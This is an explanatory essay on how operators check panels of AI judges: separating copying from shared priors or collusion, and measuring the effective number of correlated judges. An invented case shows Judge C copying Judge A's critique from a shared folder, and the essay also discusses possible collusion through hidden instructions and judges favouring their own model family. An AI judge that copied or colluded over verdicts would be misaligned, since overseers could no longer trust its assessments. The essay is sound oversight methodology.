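A shared mistake is weak evidence of copying if judges could easily make it independently. Suppose two judges both say that an answer to a savings problem is about 20 euros too low, when the correct figure is about 18. They may both have assumed daily compounding, which gives 20. If both say 47 euros, copying is more plausible because no obvious error produces that number. The operator should first check that the figure isn't in the rubric, since both judges could have taken it from there.

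Rerunning each judge in isolation can replace this guesswork with a measured error rate. If each judge mistakenly writes "47 euros" in 2 percent of isolated runs, both will do so by coincidence about once in 2,500 times. If the rate is 80 percent, they will share the mistake in 64 percent of runs, so a match is little evidence of copying.

### A case file

The following invented case concerns the savings answer, where Judge C repeated Judge A's whole critique.

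The records rule out a double save and a stored reply, but they don't show whether Judge C saw Judge A's critique. The two calls have different request identifiers and no cache reads, and they went to models from different developers through each developer's own service. Judge C's call started 20 seconds after Judge A's ended. Its input messages contain only the rubric and the answer, but Judge C ran a command that printed every file in a shared folder. The log kept only the first 100 lines of the output, and Judge A's critique isn't among them.

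The operator then runs both judges 50 times without the folder. Judge C mentions the annual compounding in 49 of its critiques but never repeats Judge A's sentence. Judge C would therefore normally make this criticism in different words. In ten more runs with the folder restored, Judge C repeats Judge A's full sentence seven times. If the folder made no difference, the chance that all seven matches would fall in those ten runs is about one in three million.

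Finally, the operator adds a fresh label for each judge and repeats the ten runs with the folder. Judge A's label appears in four of Judge C's critiques, and Judge C's label appears in none of Judge A's, so Judge C is copying from the folder.

This still isn't evidence of collusion. Judge C's instructions allowed it to consult any useful files, including those in the folder. It also gave the answer a score of 2 in 46 of the 50 isolated runs, so the copying hardly affected its grade. The operator blocks access to the folder, reruns Judge C on every item it graded with access, and uses the new verdicts.

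An allegation of collusion would need evidence about the verdicts. The operator might find messages in which the judges agree on a grade, or a hidden instruction that both received. Another sign would be that the judges favour one company's model only when they can communicate. Even then, the operator would have to establish who set this up before accusing anyone.

### From observation to likely cause

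| Observation | Likely cause | What to check before concluding |
|---|---|---|
| Same request identifier, or a reply from the evaluation software's cache | One output stored or delivered twice | That the cache read isn't the provider's prompt cache |
| No measurable difference between the judges over many critiques | One model under two names | Sample size, and that prompts and settings were the same |
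| Match recurs when the judges run apart | Common model, common prompt or shared prior | That the cache was off |
| Match recurs only with the original connections | One judge reads the other's text | That the model version didn't change between runs |
| Match never recurs | Coincidence or a passing fault | Number of reruns, and that they include the original setup |
| One judge's label in another's critique | Text passed from one to the other | Storage faults, and labels sent to the wrong judge |
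| Same mistake, which both judges also make alone | Common training data or an easy slip | Errors in the rubric or item |
| Same mistake, which neither judge makes alone | Copying, or a text that both judges saw | Input messages and opened files |
| Messages or hidden instructions about the verdict | Collusion | Whether the verdicts changed as a result |

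## Counting the verdicts of judges that are not independent

The operator dealt with Judge C's copying by blocking the shared folder and using new verdicts. Other matches need different treatment, and even a panel with no copying may provide far fewer independent opinions than it has judges.

### What to do with each grade

If the system stored one output twice, the verdict counts once, and the operator asks the judge whose reply went missing to grade the item. If one judge is confirmed to have copied another, the operator keeps the original verdict, discards the copier's, and has the copier grade again without access to the other critique. If it isn't clear which judge copied, both should grade again.

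The fresh verdict matters most in close votes. Suppose Judges A, B and C reject an answer that Judges D and E accept. If Judge C copied Judge A, dropping Judge C's vote leaves a two-to-two tie, which a fresh verdict from Judge C would break. The operator should keep that verdict whatever it is, because rerunning Judge C until it disagrees with Judge A would bias the panel in the other direction.

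If two judges turn out to be the same model, the operator should count them as one judge and give the second place to a different model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by sampling one model several times. On 419 difficult comparisons, the errors of repeated Qwen3 runs correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means the runs always fail on the same items. A jury of five runs of the smallest Qwen3 model was right 48.2 percent of the time, compared with 46.3 percent for a single run.

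If the match came from a shared prior or from chance, both verdicts stay, because both judges graded the item. Deleting one would mostly remove correct verdicts on easy items, where honest critiques match most often. But when judges share a prior, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The size of the difference depends on how often they make the same mistakes, which can't be measured from their wording.

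### Right in the same words, wrong in different ones

In an invented example, two assistants answer the savings question. The first compounds yearly and gets 1,628.89 euros. Judges A and B correctly mark it down, in nearly identical words. The second compounds monthly and correctly gets 1,647.01 euros. Judge A writes, "The final figure should be 1,628.89 euros, so the interest is overstated." Judge B writes, "Growing 5 percent a year for a decade produces less than this." Both judges have overlooked the monthly compounding and wrongly mark the answer down. A search for shared text would flag the two correct verdicts and miss the two wrong ones.

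*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a case of similar verdicts in different words. Three LLM judges gave one Thai bar-exam essay 5.5, 5.5 and 6.0, and each noted that it didn't name a decisive section of the law but reasoned acceptably. Three human examiners gave the same essay 1.0, 7.0 and 8.0. It's hard to say the LLM judges were wrong when the examiners disagreed so widely, but anyone who saw only the LLM scores would think the essay was easy to grade.

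### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

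Having the same developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Agreement was also about 13 points higher on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

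Unrelated models can agree more often than random guessing would predict, because a tempting wrong option can attract them all. For a panel, though, the cause of the agreement makes little difference, since judges misled by the same question are no better at checking one another than judges with the same training.

Accurate judges agree often simply because both are right. Two independent judges that are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no items will agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

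CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two judges agree on 91 percent of items, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to each option and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. The nine judges tested also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). A panel of similar judges may therefore favour the same candidates without any coordination.

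Building a judge differently doesn't necessarily make its errors independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted grade. They took each decision model's most confident errors on seven sets of graded work, 84 per model, and checked how three LLM judges had graded the same items. The LLM judges repeated the wrong grade in 96.0 percent of verdicts for one decision model and 86.5 percent for the other. If the errors were independent, the rates would have been about 50 and 48 percent. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because most of one model's fell on items where the human raters also disagreed. Still, the decision models wrote no explanations, so there was no text to copy or to check for overlap.

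### The effective number of judges

Suppose n judges make errors with the same variance v, and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The average of their errors then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent judges it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges with r = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

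Kohli applied this formula to nine judges that decided whether one sentence followed from another on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective judges. The majority was right 72 percent of the time, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94 percent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

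The formula also shows that removing a copy achieves little when the remaining judges share their errors. In the table, Judge C has copied Judge A, and r is the correlation between judges that graded separately.

| What the operator does | Effective judges if r = 0 | Effective judges if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all five verdicts, including the copy | 3.6 | 1.56 |
| Removes the copy | 4.0 | 1.60 |
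| Replaces the copy with a fresh verdict | 5.0 | 1.67 |

Replacing the copy adds 1.4 effective judges if the judges are otherwise independent, but only about 0.1 if r = 0.5. Removing an exact copy leaves four texts without changing the correlation among them. Reducing that correlation from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the effective number of judges from 1.6 to 2.5, a far larger gain than removing the copy gave.

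### What the effective number leaves out

Real judges differ in accuracy, and some pairs are more alike than others. If the judges' grades have equal variances, the average correlation still gives the right answer for a plain average of the grades, but it can hide a cluster of near-identical judges. Kohli checked for this with a method that doesn't assume equal correlations and got 2.16 instead of 2.18, but correlations may vary more in other panels.

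Correlation also doesn't measure an error that is the same on every item. If all five judges give every answer one point too few, their errors can be uncorrelated and their average will still be a point too low. This happened in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, where one decision model and all three LLM judges gave lower grades on average than the human raters on six of the seven sets of graded work.

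Two panels with the same effective number can have very different majority-vote error rates. Suppose three judges grade 100 items, each is wrong on 20, and each pair shares 8 errors. The correlation is 0.25 and the effective number is 2. If all three judges share the same 8 errors, the majority is wrong on 8 items. If each pair shares a different 8, the majority is wrong on 24 items, more than the 20 each judge gets wrong alone.

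*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often every model fails at once. That rate matters because a vote can't produce a right answer that no member gave. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2 percent), about two and a half times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to their average correlation. The ratio is uncertain because it is based on so few problems.

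A panel with a low effective number of judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check product descriptions with three prompts each. The resulting 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, yet their majority vote was more accurate than any single judge. This comparison probably favors the panel, because the researchers accepted most labels without human review when the panel agreed with them. In Kohli's study, however, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

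### Shared errors without an answer key

Calculating r requires knowing which verdicts are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without that knowledge. They show each judge two statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as "the final amount is too low" and "the final amount is not too low". If two judges each accept both statements, they must have accepted the same false one.

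This check gives only a minimum estimate of error, because judges that accept the false statement and reject the true one are as consistent as judges that are right. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the false statements that both models accepted. The pairs also need careful writing, because if both statements can be true, a judge that correctly accepts both would be counted as wrong.

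Disagreement can also prove that something is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) compares how often two judges give each verdict. In an example with 25 comparisons, the totals differed so much that the judges couldn't both have been right more than half the time on every type of verdict. But no such method can show that judges are correct when they agree, and a judge that copies all of another's verdicts will never set off the alarm.

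### Choosing different models

The easiest remedy is to use models from different developers, which works better than asking one model several times. In the product study, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for one model with three prompts. In Kohli's study, varying the prompt or temperature barely changed the effective number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it slightly.

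Balancing a panel of judges across model families also limits favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four model families favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Other mixes of judges picked a different winner from the balanced panel in 18.5 percent of comparisons.

The gain in independence is modest, however. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that pairing across families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. Their formula explains why. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, both accept the same false claim at the rate

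p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept 20 percent of false claims and r = 0.5, they both accept 12 percent of false claims. Lowering r to 0.4 reduces this to 10.4 percent. Halving both judges' error rates while keeping r at 0.5 reduces it to 5.5 percent, so a more accurate judge can help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the other's.

### Giving judges something to check against

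Showing judges the source text as well as the answer can make them more accurate. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They averaged the share of faulty claims each judge caught and the share of sound claims it left alone, so guessing scores 50 percent. The judges scored 57 to 59 percent without the source text and 78 to 80 percent with it, so the cheapest judge with the source beat the best one without it.

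Giving judges sources can also reduce shared errors. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small models on true claims made false by changing a number. The judges unanimously accepted 15.9 percent of the changed claims that a stronger model could detect. When they saw a trusted reference, they never unanimously accepted a false claim. On scientific claims, unanimous mistakes fell from 10 in 190 to none, although some correlation between the judges' errors remained.

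These figures depend on good references. When a simple search program chose the references for the scientific claims, the panel still rejected nearly all the false ones, but the share of true claims it accepted fell from about 60 to 30 percent. Judges may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that grading became much less reliable when the reference contradicted the answer the judge would otherwise have given. A shared reference can create new shared errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that judges with the same incomplete list of correct answers will all mark down a correct answer that the list omits, and averaging their scores can't correct this error.

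It may therefore help to give the judges different material or different tasks. For the savings answer, one judge could recalculate the total without seeing the assistant's result, another could check the answer against the bank's terms, and a third could assess the explanation. One oversight should then be less likely to affect every verdict. But all the judges in the experiments with sources received the same material, so the results don't show how much independence this would add.

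### Human checks and known answers

A person who checks only disputed items will never find the errors that all the judges share, so the sample should include items on which they agree. Scarinci and colleagues had an expert review 400 cases where the panel's majority matched the label already in the data. The expert overturned 12 of them (3 percent), but none of the 100 in which all 21 judges agreed. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 3 percent. The 9.1 percent error rate that Kohli found for unanimous verdicts is much higher, perhaps because those items were more ambiguous than product descriptions. An operator can't assume that either figure applies to another task.

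Human labels are expensive, and LLM judges can replace only some of them. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, using its verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed. People also disagree, as the Thai examiners did, so one person's check may not be enough to settle a subjective item.

Known-answer items are easier to reuse. The operator mixes in answers with planted mistakes and records which judges miss them, which gives each judge's error rate and the correlation between judges. In Kohli's study, about 200 items were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number. The operator can add these items to the isolated runs that measure normal text overlap, so the same critiques provide both baselines.

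Zhou and Lin used planted errors to decide when agreement needed a further check. They sent every claim the majority had accepted back to the panel with a trusted reference if the judges missed the same errors much more often than expected by chance. For claims with changed numbers, this reduced the share of false claims accepted from 43 percent to zero. It didn't correct the panel's wrong rejection of 42 percent of true claims, because only accepted claims were rechecked.

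Planted mistakes test judges only on the kinds of error that were planted. One panel passed Zhou and Lin's test on claims that contradicted themselves, so its verdicts were accepted without references. When the test used claims with changed numbers instead, the panel accepted up to 43 percent of the false ones. Operators should therefore base the planted mistakes on errors found in recent human checks, and repeat the test when the judges or the work they grade change.
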